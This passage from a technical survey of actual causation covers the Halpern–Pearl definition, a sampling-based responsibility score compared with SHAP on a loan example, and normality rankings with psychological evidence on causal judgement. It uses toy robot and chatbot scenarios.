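score(X) = Σ w(C, T) × P(success with C and T), over all C that contain X

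Here w(C, T) is the weight of the combination. For continuous outcomes, the analyst can replace the count of successes with a distance, such as how much further the outcome moves in the second run than in the first.

### Alice's loan

Urbaniak and colleagues' main example is a bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit and applies for a loan. The bank refuses her without checking her credit score.

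Neither Alice's gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. If she had been a man, she would have failed the credit check, and if she had been a woman with good credit, she would still have been refused. Under the HP definition, this case works like that of the robot that checks its battery before the rain sensor. Alice never actually failed a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is a cause and her credit isn't.

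For PCI, the suspects are gender and credit, and the only possible witness is whether she failed a check. There are three sets of suspects to change (gender, credit or both), and the witness can be held fixed or not, so there are six combinations, each with a weight of 1/6. The table's last column is for a less rigid bank, which checks 20 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men, rejects anyone it doesn't check, and occasionally departs from the result of the check.

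| Changed | Check result held? | Loan under the strict rule? | Chance of a loan at the less rigid bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | no | no | 0.045 |
| Gender | yes | yes | 0.71 |
| Credit | no | no | 0.18 |
| Credit | yes | no | 0 |
| Both | no | yes | 0.9 |
| Both | yes | yes | 0.71 |

Under the strict rule, three of the four combinations that include gender succeed, which gives it a score of 3/6, or 0.5. Credit succeeds in two, for a score of 0.33. At the less rigid bank, the scores are 0.39 for gender and 0.30 for credit. (Urbaniak and colleagues print 0.263 and 0.199. Those figures match a variant of the method that draws separate combinations for the two runs, and the order is the same.)

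Gender ranks above credit because the analyst sometimes holds the check result fixed as a witness. If the analyst never did so, the scores at the less rigid bank would be 0.315 for gender and 0.36 for credit. Gender scores higher only if the analyst holds the check result fixed in more than about 16 per cent of the draws. Because the ranking depends on the weights, an analyst who reports a PCI score should report them too.

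### When does a positive score mean an actual cause?

Credit gets a positive score even under the strict rule, where it isn't a cause. All of that score comes from combinations that also change gender, which the average includes because it has no equivalent of the minimality condition, AC3.

Urbaniak and colleagues prove that with suitable weights and alternative values, a positive score corresponds exactly to an actual cause. For a single event, the following conditions are enough:

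- The model is deterministic, its variables have finitely many values, and the analyst knows the context.
- Each draw changes only one suspect.
- Every possible witness set and every alternative value has some chance of being drawn.

The score is then positive exactly when at least one combination removes the outcome, which is condition AC2. A single event always meets AC3. For Alice, gender scores 1/4 and credit scores 0.

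Changing one candidate cause at a time would miss joint causes, such as the robot's low battery together with the rain. To find these, an algorithm has to score sets of candidates and discard any set that contains a smaller set with a positive score. If the context is uncertain, a positive score shows only that the event may have been a cause.

### Comparison with SHAP

SHAP, one of the most widely used tools for explaining predictions, applies Shapley values to a model's output. It takes the difference between the prediction for one person and the average prediction, and divides it among that person's features.

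The less rigid bank approves 28.1 per cent of all applicants, 9 per cent of women, 2.25 per cent of people with bad credit, and no women with bad credit. Learning that Alice is a woman lowers her predicted chance of approval by 19.1 points if her bad credit isn't yet known, and by 2.25 points if it is. The average is 10.7 points for her gender, and the same calculation gives 17.4 points for her credit, so SHAP ranks credit above gender.

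Bob is a man with bad credit whom the bank refused. SHAP also gives gender the same importance for him as for Alice, apart from the sign. But being male only got Bob a credit check, which he failed. PCI scores gender more than ten times higher for Alice than for Bob.

A variant called Causal SHAP accounts for the effects of intervening on a feature, but it gives the same results here because gender and credit don't affect each other. Urbaniak and colleagues then added the result of the check as a third feature. Causal SHAP still ranked Alice's credit first, at 0.176 compared with 0.097 for her gender. It gave no result for Bob because it needed a prediction for someone with good credit who failed the check, a combination the model rules out.

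These results don't make SHAP's arithmetic wrong, because SHAP describes how a prediction differs from the average, while the HP definition and PCI concern how a particular outcome came about. Unlike SHAP, PCI needs a causal model that can generate counterfactuals, and a model that fits the data well may still get the counterfactuals wrong.

### Larger models

Urbaniak and colleagues tested how PCI scales by comparing it with an exhaustive search of every subset on enlarged versions of the rock-throwing case, with a limit of 60 minutes. The exhaustive search reached the limit at about 17 variables, and PCI reached it at between 73 and 145, depending on the settings. PCI identified the right cause at least 85 per cent of the time with up to about 60 variables by one of their accounts, and with up to 89 by another.

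In this test, if holding some variables fixed reveals a cause, holding more of them fixed does too, so the program could focus on small witness sets without missing much. Other models may not have this property.

PCI can also handle continuous quantities, which ISI and beam search don't do directly. In a simulated epidemic with a lockdown and a mask policy, the but-for test couldn't separate the two policies' contributions to peak size. PCI assigned the lockdown about twice as much responsibility as the mask policy, and ranked it first in 18 of 20 simulated epidemics.

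The largest application was a deployed model for valuing property, with components trained on millions of data points. PCI spread responsibility across many of the model's variables, including those early in the causal chain, while SHAP concentrated it on a few near the end. Nobody knows the true causes of these valuations, and a confidentiality agreement prevents the researchers from naming the variables. So the application shows that PCI can run on a model of this size, but not that PCI's scores are right.

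### Rare witness sets

Sampling doesn't remove the difficulty of computing actual causes. Suppose there are 20 possible witnesses and only one of the 2²⁰ witness sets reveals the cause. If every set is equally likely to be drawn, a random draw finds that set about once in a million attempts, which is no better than testing them all. After 10,000 draws, the chance of having found it is about 1 per cent.

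In Halpern's translation of satisfiability, a formula with only one solution gives a cause with only one witness set. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case, finding rare dependencies by sampling can take as much computation as finding them by enumeration.

Sampling small witness sets more often helps if the analyst has reason to think that a small one will work. With 20 possible witnesses, only 211 sets have at most two members. But if the only witness set that works has ten members, sampling only these 211 sets will never find it.

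Beam search can miss a cause in a similar way if the score ranks other candidates higher. So a positive result from either method is stronger evidence than a negative one. One run of a deterministic model can confirm a single event that the search reports, but only an exact method can rule out an event that the search doesn't report.

Sometimes, though, an analyst may want rare witness sets to have little weight. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine someone who drops a lit match beside a petrol pump and starts a fire. In another version, the match falls 200 feet away and sets fire to a passing squirrel's tail, and the squirrel panics and runs to the pump. Under the HP definition, dropping the match is a cause of the fire in both versions. With suitable weights, PCI can give it a lower score in the second, but the analyst must first decide which circumstances are freakish.

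## How does normality limit what counts as a cause?

A faster algorithm doesn't help if the list of causes it should find is far too long. Suppose a gardener whose job is to water some flowers neglects them during a hot week, and they die. They would have lived if the gardener had watered them, but also if the Queen of England or anyone else on Earth had, so everyone's failure to water them passes the but-for test. Philosophers call this the Queen of England problem. *Absence and Abnormality* gives a more recent version in which Jeff Bezos fails to water the plants.

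Explanations of agents have the same problem. Suppose a robot gets stuck in a doorway. A passer-by could have freed it, a technician could have recalled it, and a power cut could have kept it in its dock. In a model with variables for these events, the absence of each one is a cause. The analyst can leave these variables out, but may need them for other questions. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) makes this point about the hundred doctors who could have treated Billy. A model of the hospital may have to include the other doctors because they have patients of their own.

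### Same equations, different verdicts

Some pairs of cases have the same equations but seem to deserve different verdicts. One pair consists of the forest fire with two sources, lightning and a match, and the bodyguard's antidote in coffee that the assassin didn't poison. Let N mean that there is no poison and T that there is an antidote:

- Fire := lightning or match
- Survival := N or T

Under the modified HP definition, both events in each case are parts of a cause, as with the robot's low battery and the rain. That seems right for the fire, but most people would say the antidote did nothing to save the victim, because there was no poison to counteract.

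The second pair of cases involves preemption. In the first case, an assassin's poisoned drink causes a death, but a backup would have poisoned the drink if the assassin hadn't. In the second, a staged attack, a colleague poisons the drink only because the bodyguard has already added an antidote. With the variables suitably relabelled, the two cases have the same equations, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though it also brought about the only threat.

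In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) call this the problem of isomorphism. It affects every definition that uses only the equations and the actual values. A more detailed model can sometimes avoid it. If the coffee model has a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison, the assassin's restraint is a cause by itself and the antidote isn't part of any cause.

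### Ranking the alternatives

Halpern's 2008 repair adds information about what is normal. It builds on an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that when people imagine how an event could have been avoided, they tend to change something exceptional rather than something routine. For example, someone who leaves work at the usual time but gets home late because of heavy traffic blames the traffic rather than not leaving ten minutes earlier.

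A world, in this context, is a choice of value for every modelled variable, whether or not the values obey the equations. Halpern gives each world a rank, with higher numbers for stranger worlds. An event is a cause only if the alternative that shows the outcome's dependence on it is no stranger than what happened. The ranks for Billy's doctors are:

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| No doctor is assigned to Billy and none treats him | 0 |
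| One doctor is assigned and treats him | 1 |
| One doctor is assigned and nobody treats him | 2 |
| One doctor is assigned and another treats him | 3 |

If doctor 1 was assigned but nobody treated Billy, the actual world has rank 2. Doctor 1's omission is a cause of Billy's staying ill because treating him would have lowered the rank to 1, while the other 99 omissions aren't causes because treatment by any of those doctors would have raised it to 3. A fixed list of far-fetched events couldn't give this result, because treating Billy is reasonable for whichever doctor is assigned to him.

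Halpern allows alternatives that are exactly as normal as the actual world. If he excluded them, no voter would be a cause of the result in a 6–5 election where every voting pattern was equally normal.

In the coffee example, Halpern's ranks don't support the conclusion that the antidote is not a cause. Halpern gives rank 0 to coffee with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to coffee with one of them, and rank 2 to coffee with both. What happened (antidote only) and the alternative (poison only) therefore both have rank 1, so the rule still allows the antidote as a cause. To exclude it, poison would have to rank as stranger than antidote.

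Halpern and Hitchcock replace the numbers with a partial ranking, in which some worlds can't be compared. They write s ≽ s′ if world s is at least as normal as world s′. A causal model together with such a ranking is an extended causal model. In the notation of the modified definition, AC2 gains a clause:

s(X ← x′, W ← w, u) ≽ s(u)

The world on the left is the witness world, which results from changing the candidate cause while holding the witness set fixed, and the world on the right is the actual world. Halpern and Hitchcock added the clause to the 2005 definition, and Halpern's book *Actual Causality* (2016) also applies it to the modified definition.

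One world is more normal than another if at least one variable has a more typical value in it and none has a less typical value. If each world is more typical in some respect, they are incomparable, unless the analyst has a reason to rank them. Both poison and antidote are atypical in coffee, so the actual world and the witness world are incomparable, and the antidote isn't a cause. The assassin's decision not to use poison isn't a cause either, so the victim's survival has no cause in this model. Halpern and Hitchcock don't find this result especially counterintuitive.

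In the staged attack, the witness world has poison but no antidote. The colleague would have to be a murderer, which is less typical than being a fraud, so the antidote again isn't a cause. For the assassin with a backup, the witness world has no poison at all, because the backup fails to step in. Halpern and Hitchcock treat this as typical, since people don't usually poison drinks, even though it breaks the backup's equation. The verdicts therefore differ because of judgements about how people behave, which the analyst has to supply. *Causal Models and Default* (Nappo, 2016) argues that adding a ranking isn't enough to solve the problem.

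### The gardener and the Queen

The flowers die if the weather is hot and neither the gardener nor the Queen waters them. Suppose that cool weather is typical, and that the gardener typically waters the flowers and the Queen doesn't. The model has 16 worlds, but only four of them matter:

| World | Weather | Gardener waters | Queen waters | Flowers | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
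| What happened | hot | no | no | die | |
| Cool weather | cool | no | no | live | more normal |
| Gardener waters | hot | yes | no | live | more normal |
| Queen waters | hot | no | yes | live | less normal |

The heat and the gardener's failure are causes, and the Queen's failure isn't.

Halpern and Hitchcock also rank causes by how normal their most normal witness world is. So far, the heat and the gardener's failure cannot be ranked against each other, because cool weather and a diligent gardener are each typical in a different respect. If neglecting a job is less typical than a hot week, the world in which the gardener waters is more normal than the world with cool weather, and the gardener's failure is the better cause.

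Philosophers disagree about whether failures to act can be causes at all. Halpern and Hitchcock represent four positions as different rankings of the same worlds:

| View of failures to act | Ranking | Gardener's failure | Queen's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never causes | watering by anyone is less normal than what happened | no | no |
| Secondary causes | watering is at least as normal as what happened, but less normal than cool weather | weaker cause than the heat | weaker cause than the heat |
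| Full causes | watering is as normal as cool weather | cause | cause |
| Causes if someone should have acted | watering is at least as normal as what happened only for the gardener | cause | no |

Beebee (2004), for example, holds the first view and denies that neglecting office plants causes their death. The ranking makes the disagreement precise but doesn't settle it.

How highly one person's conduct ranks as a cause can also depend on what another person does. Suppose that Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Halpern and Hitchcock treat Bob's failure to notice the petrol as more typical than Anne's negligence, and malice as less typical than either. Anne's negligence is therefore the better cause of the fire if Bob didn't notice the petrol, but Bob's malice is the better cause if he threw the cigarette maliciously. In the malicious case, the law goes further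 and doesn't count Anne as a cause at all.

Grades can also explain why remote causes seem weak. In an Irish case of 1877, a match ignited a cask of rum, the ship burned, the insurer lost a lot of money, and a ruined insurance executive committed suicide. The match could lead to the suicide only because there was rum nearby, other flammable material near the rum, a policy with that insurer and an unstable executive. The insurer's loss could lead to the suicide with only the last of these conditions, so as a cause it has a more normal witness world and a higher grade.

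### What does "normal" mean?

"Normal" can mean usual, as in normal rainfall. It can also mean following a moral or other rule, or working properly, as a heart or car engine should. Halpern and Hitchcock allow one ranking to cover all three senses because they think that people move easily between these senses and that all three affect causal judgements in similar ways.

The senses of "normal" can conflict, though. Suppose the sensor the robot uses to call the lift has been broken for months, so most of the robot's deliveries are late. The fault is a cause of today's late delivery if normal means working as designed, but not if it means statistically common, because a working sensor would then be unusual. An operator who wants to know what to repair needs the fault to count as a cause, but a ranking based on how often things happen in the robot's logs would exclude it.

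Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, separate what is likely to happen from what should happen. In their models, each event has a probability of happening and can also have a second probability that represents how things should go. If professors in an office usually take pens although a rule forbids it, taking a pen might have a probability of 0.7 of happening and a second probability close to 0.

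### How large is a ranking?

A model with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ worlds. Five variables give 32 worlds, and there are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways to rank them without ties. Fifty variables give more than 10¹⁵ worlds, and storing a single ranking of them would take about seven petabytes.

Halpern's book includes a compact representation that Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, worked out. Instead of ranking whole worlds, the analyst states which values are typical for each variable, given the variables that directly affect it. If each of 50 variables has at most three such inputs, this takes no more than 400 table rows. Two default rules reduce the work further:

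- A variable typically obeys its equation.
- Degrees of typicality for different variables are incomparable unless the analyst says otherwise.

For the forest fire, the analyst only has to add that lightning is less typical than no lightning and a dropped match less typical than no match, and the ranking of all eight worlds follows. If the analyst also says that arson is less typical than lightning, a fire started by lightning alone ranks as more normal than one started by arson alone.

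The drawback of the default rules is that they leave a smaller share of pairs of worlds comparable in larger models. In the forest-fire model, 19 of the 28 pairs can be compared. With ten yes-or-no variables, the share falls to 11 per cent, and with twenty to 0.6 per cent. A witness world that cannot be compared with the actual world fails the normality clause, so leaving the two unranked has the same effect as ranking the witness world as less normal.

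### Does the clause shrink the search?

Checking the clause takes little extra work. Under the default rules, variables that the analyst neither changes nor holds fixed are equally typical in both worlds, so the analyst only has to compare the others and never has to write out the whole ranking.

But the normality clause doesn't reduce the worst-case complexity. If all worlds are equally normal, the clause excludes nothing, and deciding whether a single event is a cause is then the same problem that Halpern proved NP-complete.

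The search does shrink if the analyst keeps both default rules. Holding a variable fixed makes a difference only if its equation would have given it another value. The held value then violates the equation, which makes the witness world less typical in that respect than the actual one. The clause therefore rejects every witness set that makes a difference, and only but-for tests remain. For a single yes-or-no event, one run of the model then gives the answer. However, the HP definition loses the witness sets that allowed it to handle preemption.

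For example, the witness world for Suzy's throw is the one in which Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and misses. If that world is abnormal, her throw alone is no longer a cause, and the cause is both children's throws together. Halpern finds this verdict inappropriate and responds that the world doesn't seem so abnormal. Rosenberg and Glymour, in their review of *Actual Causality*, object that he seems to be adjusting the ranking to keep Suzy's throw as a cause. An analyst can make such exceptions, but each variable that may be held at a value contrary to its equation goes back into the search.

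The example also shows that an algorithm has to apply the clause while searching for causes, because removing the abnormal ones afterwards can give the wrong result. Without the clause, Suzy's throw and her rock's hitting the bottle are both causes, so TrAC and exact ISI would discard any larger set that contains either of them. Removing these two as abnormal would then leave no causes, although the two throws together are a cause under the extended definition.

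The first default rule also creates a problem for actions. Suppose a robot's deterministic policy turns it left at the top of some stairs and it falls. Turning right in the same state would have broken its policy equation, so that alternative is less normal than what happened, and the left turn isn't a cause of the fall. For the same reason, the insurer's loss in the ship example is no longer a cause of the suicide under the modified definition, though the match still is. Halpern and Hitchcock avoided this by using the 2005 definition, which allows earlier events to take other values.

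Beckers and Vennekens raise the same objection with an abstract example. They solve it by no longer treating the intervention as a violation of the equations and by considering separately how normal the absence of the candidate cause would have been. Another solution is to specify what the robot should have done. If it should have turned right, that alternative is more normal than what happened, regardless of the robot's policy.

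### When the actual world is very normal or very strange

When everything goes as usual, the clause may leave no causes. If a gardener waters the flowers every day and they live, neglecting them would be less normal than what happened, so the watering doesn't count as a cause of their survival. The same would apply to a robot that completes a routine delivery. As Rosenberg and Glymour explain, Halpern responds by no longer requiring witness worlds to be at least as normal as the actual world, and compares them only with each other. A day without watering is more normal than soil without nutrients or a sun that doesn't shine, so watering is the best cause.

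Numerical ranks can be too permissive when a lot has gone wrong. Suppose the delivery robot docks if its battery is low or it is raining, unless the Queen telephones to send it back out. Let a low battery add 2 to a world's rank, rain add 1 and a call from the Queen add 2. On a rainy day with a low battery and no call, the rank is 3. If the battery had been full and the Queen had called, the robot would have stayed out, and the rank would still have been 3 because removing the low battery offsets adding the call. Neither change would qualify by itself, since the robot would still dock in the rain with a full battery, and a call alone would raise the rank to 5. The low battery and the Queen's failure to call are therefore a joint cause of the docking.

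A partial ranking excludes this cause because the two worlds are incomparable, but it can also exclude obvious causes. In an example from Beckers and Vennekens, a contestant wins a car if a ten-sided die shows 1. Otherwise, the contestant throws it 100 more times and wins if none of those throws shows 1. The first throw shows 1. If it hadn't, the contestant would almost certainly have lost, yet the clause excludes it as a cause. To lose, the contestant would have to throw a 1 later, which is atypical, so no losing world is at least as normal as what happened.

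Beckers and Vennekens add up the probabilities of all the losing worlds instead of looking for one that is normal enough. They multiply the chance of losing without the lucky throw, which is almost 1, by the chance that the throw wouldn't have been lucky, which is 0.9. This gives the throw a causal strength of about 0.9. If any number below 7 had won on the first throw, the throw's strength would be 0.4, though it still wouldn't count as a cause under the normality clause. But their method needs a probability for every chance event, while Halpern and Hitchcock need only a rough order of normality.

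## Is normality part of causation or of human judgement?

The normality clause and its rivals are meant to match what people say about causes, so they depend on evidence about how people judge causation. Psychologists have collected a lot of this evidence, and some of it fits the clause badly. Philosophers also disagree about whether a definition of causation should match these judgements.

### Pens, motion detectors and dice

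The best-known story comes from Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take pens, despite the receptionist's reminders. One Monday an assistant and Professor Smith each take one, and later the receptionist needs to take an important message but has no pens left. People who read this tended to say that the professor caused the problem, although the assistant's taking a pen made just as much difference.

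*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes two follow-up studies. When the rules let everybody take pens, people were less inclined to say the professor caused the problem. When professors always took pens against the rules and assistants never took the pens they were allowed, people still tended to pick the professor. So the effect doesn't depend only on which behaviour is rarer.

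When someone breaks a rule, it also changes how people judge the others involved. In an 1870 American case, a man sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt then hid it where they knew the child could find it, and the child was injured. The court held that the seller wasn't the cause of the injury because the two women had been negligent. In *Causal superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) looked for the same pattern in four experiments, asking people to rate their agreement with causal statements from 1 to 7.

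In the first experiment, 60 people read about Sue, who buys the left half of a pair of bookends, and Bill, who either buys or steals the right half from a friend. When Bill stole his half, agreement that he caused them to have the pair rose from 4.8 to 6.0, and agreement that Sue did fell from 4.4 to 3.4. In the second experiment, 120 people read about Billy and Suzy, whose logging in to a computer at the same moment deletes some emails. People rated Suzy as less of a cause when company rules barred Billy from logging in at that time. They did so even when the deleted emails contained viruses, so they weren't just trying to clear her of blame for something bad.

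The other two experiments varied how the causes combine. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter a room together and set off a motion detector, which needs two people in one version and only one in the other. In another, Alex wins a game if he gets both heads on a coin and a high enough dice roll in one version, or either one in the other. Icard and colleagues then ran two experiments with similar stories, but asked about the person or event that broke the norm. They recruited 480 people for each and kept those who answered questions about the story correctly.

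| What people rated | What changed | Rating if both were needed | Rating if either was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy, with the motion detector (240 people) | Billy broke a rule | 4.1 → 2.5 | 4.6 → 4.5 |
| The coin flip (120 people) | the dice roll was unlikely | 5.2 → 2.9 | 4.3 → 4.5 |
| Billy, in four stories (426 people) | Billy broke a rule | 3.4 → 5.6 | 4.2 → 3.3 |
| A chance event, in four stories (370 people) | that event was unlikely | 4.6 → 5.6 | 4.7 → 3.9 |

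When both events are needed for the outcome, an abnormal event gets a higher causal rating and lowers the other event's rating. When either event is enough, an abnormal event gets a lower rating and leaves the other's roughly unchanged.

The last of these effects is hard to explain in terms of blame. If people called Billy a cause because they wanted to blame him, breaking a rule should raise his rating in both structures. Icard and colleagues accept that blame may play some part. The rise was smaller in the one story with a good outcome, perhaps because people don't like to give wrongdoers credit.

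The effect is also a problem for Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of causes. If both events are needed, undoing the improper one leads to a more normal world than undoing the proper one, so the improper event is the better cause. But if either is enough, the outcome disappears only in the world where neither happens. That is the witness world for both events, so they get the same grade, and nothing in the ranking favours the proper one. *Following the FAD* presents further evidence that neither the 2005 HP definition nor two theories that add normality to it match ordinary judgements in variations on a simple story. (FAD stands for "folk attribution desideratum", the requirement that a theory agree with such judgements.)

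### Sampling what might have happened

Icard and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people imagine alternatives at random, and imagine normal events more often than abnormal ones. "Normal" here mixes what usually happens with what should happen. An event's causal strength comes from repeating three steps:

1. Imagine the event either happening or not, in proportion to how normal each is.
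2. If it doesn't happen, keep the other events as they were, and count a success if the outcome disappears.
3. If it does happen, draw the other events afresh, and count a success if the outcome still occurs.

The strength is the share of successes:

strength(C) = P(C doesn't happen) × necessity + P(C happens) × sufficiency

In this example, the two delivery robots each have a low battery on a rainy day. Normality here means frequency, with a probability of 0.1 for a low battery and 0.2 for rain. The stubborn robot docks only if both conditions hold. Its low battery has a necessity of 1, because without it the robot would have stayed out, and a sufficiency of 0.2, the chance of rain. The strength of the low battery as a cause is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. The same calculation for rain gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the rarer event is the stronger cause.

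For the robot that docks if either condition holds, each condition has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, because the other condition would have sent the robot home anyway. The strengths are therefore 0.1 for the low battery and 0.2 for the rain, so the more common event is now the stronger cause. Imagining an event's absence adds to its causal strength only when the event is necessary for the outcome, and people imagine the absence of abnormal events more often.

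The formula correctly predicts the direction in which ratings change, but not how high they are. In Alex's game, the coin has a strength of 0.99 if both results are needed and the dice roll is likely, 0.51 if both are needed and the roll is unlikely, and 0.50 if either result is enough. The last two strengths are almost equal, yet people rated the coin at 2.9 in the first of these cases and about 4.4 in the second. Icard and colleagues claim only to predict directions, and they didn't test whether people draw samples in their heads.

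Quillien and Lucas proposed a different measure in 2023. On their account, people imagine situations that are both likely in general and similar to what happened, and call an event a cause to the extent that it correlates with the outcome across those situations. Suppose that the battery and the weather each keep their actual state in half of the imagined situations and are redrawn at their usual odds in the rest. The battery is then low in 55 per cent of the situations, and it rains in 60 per cent. For the stubborn robot, docking correlates more strongly with the low battery (0.63) than with the rain (0.57). For the other robot, the order reverses again, with 0.52 for the low battery and 0.57 for the rain.

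### Causes that help the listener

Both measures describe how a single person thinks when judging causes. But people usually name a cause to answer somebody's question, and Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, argue that a good answer helps the listener to act. They start from a definition that counts every contributing event as a cause, then choose among these causes according to the listener's needs.

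Sometimes the speaker knows what the listener has to decide. A thatched house burns down during a drought, and a neighbour with a thatched roof asks why. The thatch and the drought may both be causes, but the neighbour can replace a roof and can't end a drought, so the thatch is the better answer.

Harding and colleagues use a game to model the case where the speaker doesn't know what the listener wants to do. The listener picks one variable, then faces situations drawn as often as they normally occur, and scores a point whenever changing that variable would change the outcome. The speaker should name the cause that leads the listener to the best pick. With the stubborn robot, changing the battery level matters only when it rains, and changing the weather matters only when the battery is low. With the other robot, changing the battery level matters only on dry days, and changing the weather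 matters only when the battery is full.

| Measure | Stubborn robot: battery | Stubborn robot: rain | Other robot: battery | Other robot: rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icard and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Quillien and Lucas | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Harding and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

All three favour the battery for the stubborn robot and the rain for the other robot. But a variable's score in the game depends only on how common the other cause is. The game can therefore explain why a speaker would name Billy rather than Suzy. Unless people were judging Billy by comparison with Suzy, though, it doesn't explain why his own rating changed when he broke a rule.

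Listeners can also draw inferences from which cause an explanation names. Harding and colleagues cite experiments in which people who heard an explanation and knew which event was abnormal could infer whether both events had been needed. A program that explains agents to people could therefore mislead them if it always named the rarest cause. It would say that the robot docked because of its low battery, and some listeners would wrongly conclude that the robot wouldn't have docked without the rain.

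### Are defaults needed at all?

The experiments show how people judge causes, but not that norms belong in the definition of a cause. In *Cause without Default*, Blanchard and Schaffer (2017) give three reasons for leaving norms out of the definition.

First, they think careful modelling makes defaults unnecessary. One of their rules is that a variable should have only values we are willing to take seriously. Nobody takes seriously the possibility that the Queen would water the flowers, so she shouldn't be in the model. The gardener's failure to water them is then a cause of their death, and the Queen's isn't. Second, "normal" has several meanings that can conflict, which gives the theorist "leeway to hand-write the result she wants". Third, they hold that people have a concept of causation free of norms, and that norms bias how people apply it.

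The lower ratings that some rule-breakers get are evidence against a bias that comes from wanting to blame, but they don't rule out a bias affecting which alternatives people think of. Icard and colleagues regard the sampling of normal alternatives as part of how causal thinking works, while Blanchard and Schaffer could accept that people do this and call it a source of error. More ratings of the same sort can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which judgements are correct.

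In *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, Fischer replies that the first objection undermines the other two, because whether a possibility is worth taking seriously depends on much the same ideas about what is normal. Someone with the odd belief that watering the flowers is the Queen's job and not the gardener's would build a model with only the Queen in it. Norms still determine which variables the model includes, and they are harder to see there than in a separate ranking.

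Fischer grants that pairs of cases with the same equations don't show that defaults are necessary, but defends defaults as a way to make disagreements clearer. The example is a dispute over sea rescue missions near Libya. Frontex, the European border agency, argued that the missions had contributed to a rise in migrant deaths between 2015 and 2016 by encouraging more crossings in worse boats. The research group Forensic Oceanography disputed that link and pointed to other factors, such as the supply of seaworthy vessels and the role of Libyan militias. It also treated the presence of rescuers as normal, whereas Frontex presented the missions as new.

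If one side leaves a factor out of its model, the other can't tell whether that side thinks the factor makes no difference, which is a factual claim, or thinks changing it is out of the question, which is a value judgement. Fischer proposes that both sides use one model that contains every disputed factor. They can then argue about facts through the model's equations and about values through its defaults.

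McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* tries to do without norms. McDonald objects that if office rules about pens help to determine what causes what, causation is no longer a feature of the world independent of what people think. McDonald instead proposes a rule about which variables a model must include. A variable that merely passes on an influence, such as the fall of a gun's hammer between the pull of the trigger and the shot, is optional. But a variable is compulsory if it depends on one event in the model and affects another, and the first event also affects the second by a separate route.

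The rule therefore requires the extra variable that resolved the case of the bodyguard's needless antidote, because whether any poison was neutralised depends on the poison, which also affects survival directly. For the robot that checks its rain sensor only if its battery is fine, the model must include the result of that check, because the result depends on the battery, which also affects docking directly. A robot that considers both conditions at once has no such event to include. For agents, then, the rule favours models that show how the decision was reached, though a model of a large neural network could have to include a great many variables.

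McDonald's rule doesn't help with failures to act, as McDonald acknowledges. If the model includes the Queen, her failure to water the flowers still counts as a cause of their death. The rule also counts the antidote as a cause of survival in the staged attack, where the poison is there only because of the antidote. McDonald finds that verdict tolerable. There is also no sure way to check that a model contains every compulsory variable. McDonald suggests looking for obvious omissions and comparing the verdicts with intuition, but concedes that this isn't ideal.

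### Explanations for people and for debugging

A filter based on norms could do the most harm to an engineer who is debugging an agent. On the rainy day with a low battery, all three measures favour the rain as the cause of the first robot's docking. Rain is a good target in general, because waterproofing the robot would keep it out on 90 per cent of rainy days, but on that day the low battery would have sent it home anyway. To find out what would have changed that run, the engineer needs the joint cause, the low battery and the rain, which the HP definition gives without any ranking.

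The list of causes may still be far too long. An engineer can shorten it by asking only about things the team could change, such as the code, the sensors or the maintenance schedule. This limits which causes are reported, in the spirit of Harding and colleagues, without changing what counts as a cause. It also keeps faults that have become routine, which a filter based on frequency would remove.

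A long list of causes is little use to a passenger, a customer or a court, and people will read meaning into whichever cause comes first. Ranking the causes by norms makes the explanation easier to understand, but somebody has to choose the norms. Suppose a delivery robot and a cyclist collide on a path, and the crash wouldn't have happened if either had been absent. The company's rules allow robots on the path but not cyclists, while the city's rules allow cyclists but not robots. If proper behaviour has a normality of 0.9 and improper behaviour 0.1, the formula of Icard and colleagues gives whoever broke the rules a causal strength of 0.99 and the other party 0.19. Switching from the company's rules to the city's swaps the two numbers, although nothing about the crash has changed.

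Similarly, Icard and colleagues cite a study of real disagreements about abortion and euthanasia, in which people with opposing moral views also gave opposing answers about what the people involved had caused. A company that explains its own agents using its own norms would therefore tend to find that other people caused the accidents. As a safeguard based on Fischer's division of labour, the company could publish the causal model with both parties in it and state separately whose rules put one of them first. The cyclist could then challenge the rules without disputing how the crash happened.

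## Can normality be learned from data?

Nobody can specify in advance which positions are normal for every object around a robot, because whether a position matters depends on where everything else is. Some researchers therefore try to learn from recorded experience which events to leave out, rather than write down rules as the company and the city could in the collision example.

*Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) begins with a robot that pushes a block along a line. The robot always moves two units to the right. It starts at position 49, with the block just ahead at 50 and an obstacle behind them at 20. The block ends up at 52.

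The robot's position is a but-for cause of the block's movement, because the block would have stayed put if the robot had been far away. But the obstacle's position is also a but-for cause, whether the obstacle is 30 metres away or 3 million, because an obstacle directly in front of the block would have stopped it. In a room full of obstacles, the position of every one is a cause. *Type and Token Causality* groups this with the Queen of England problem.

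Ignoring distant objects would solve the problem for the block but not in general. In another example, a chatbot repeats whatever its user types, unless an engineer takes one particular action out of a thousand, which crashes it. The engineer's not taking that action is a but-for cause of every message, and ignoring distant objects would not rule it out. In nearly all states, neither the obstacle in the first example nor the engineer in the second makes a difference.

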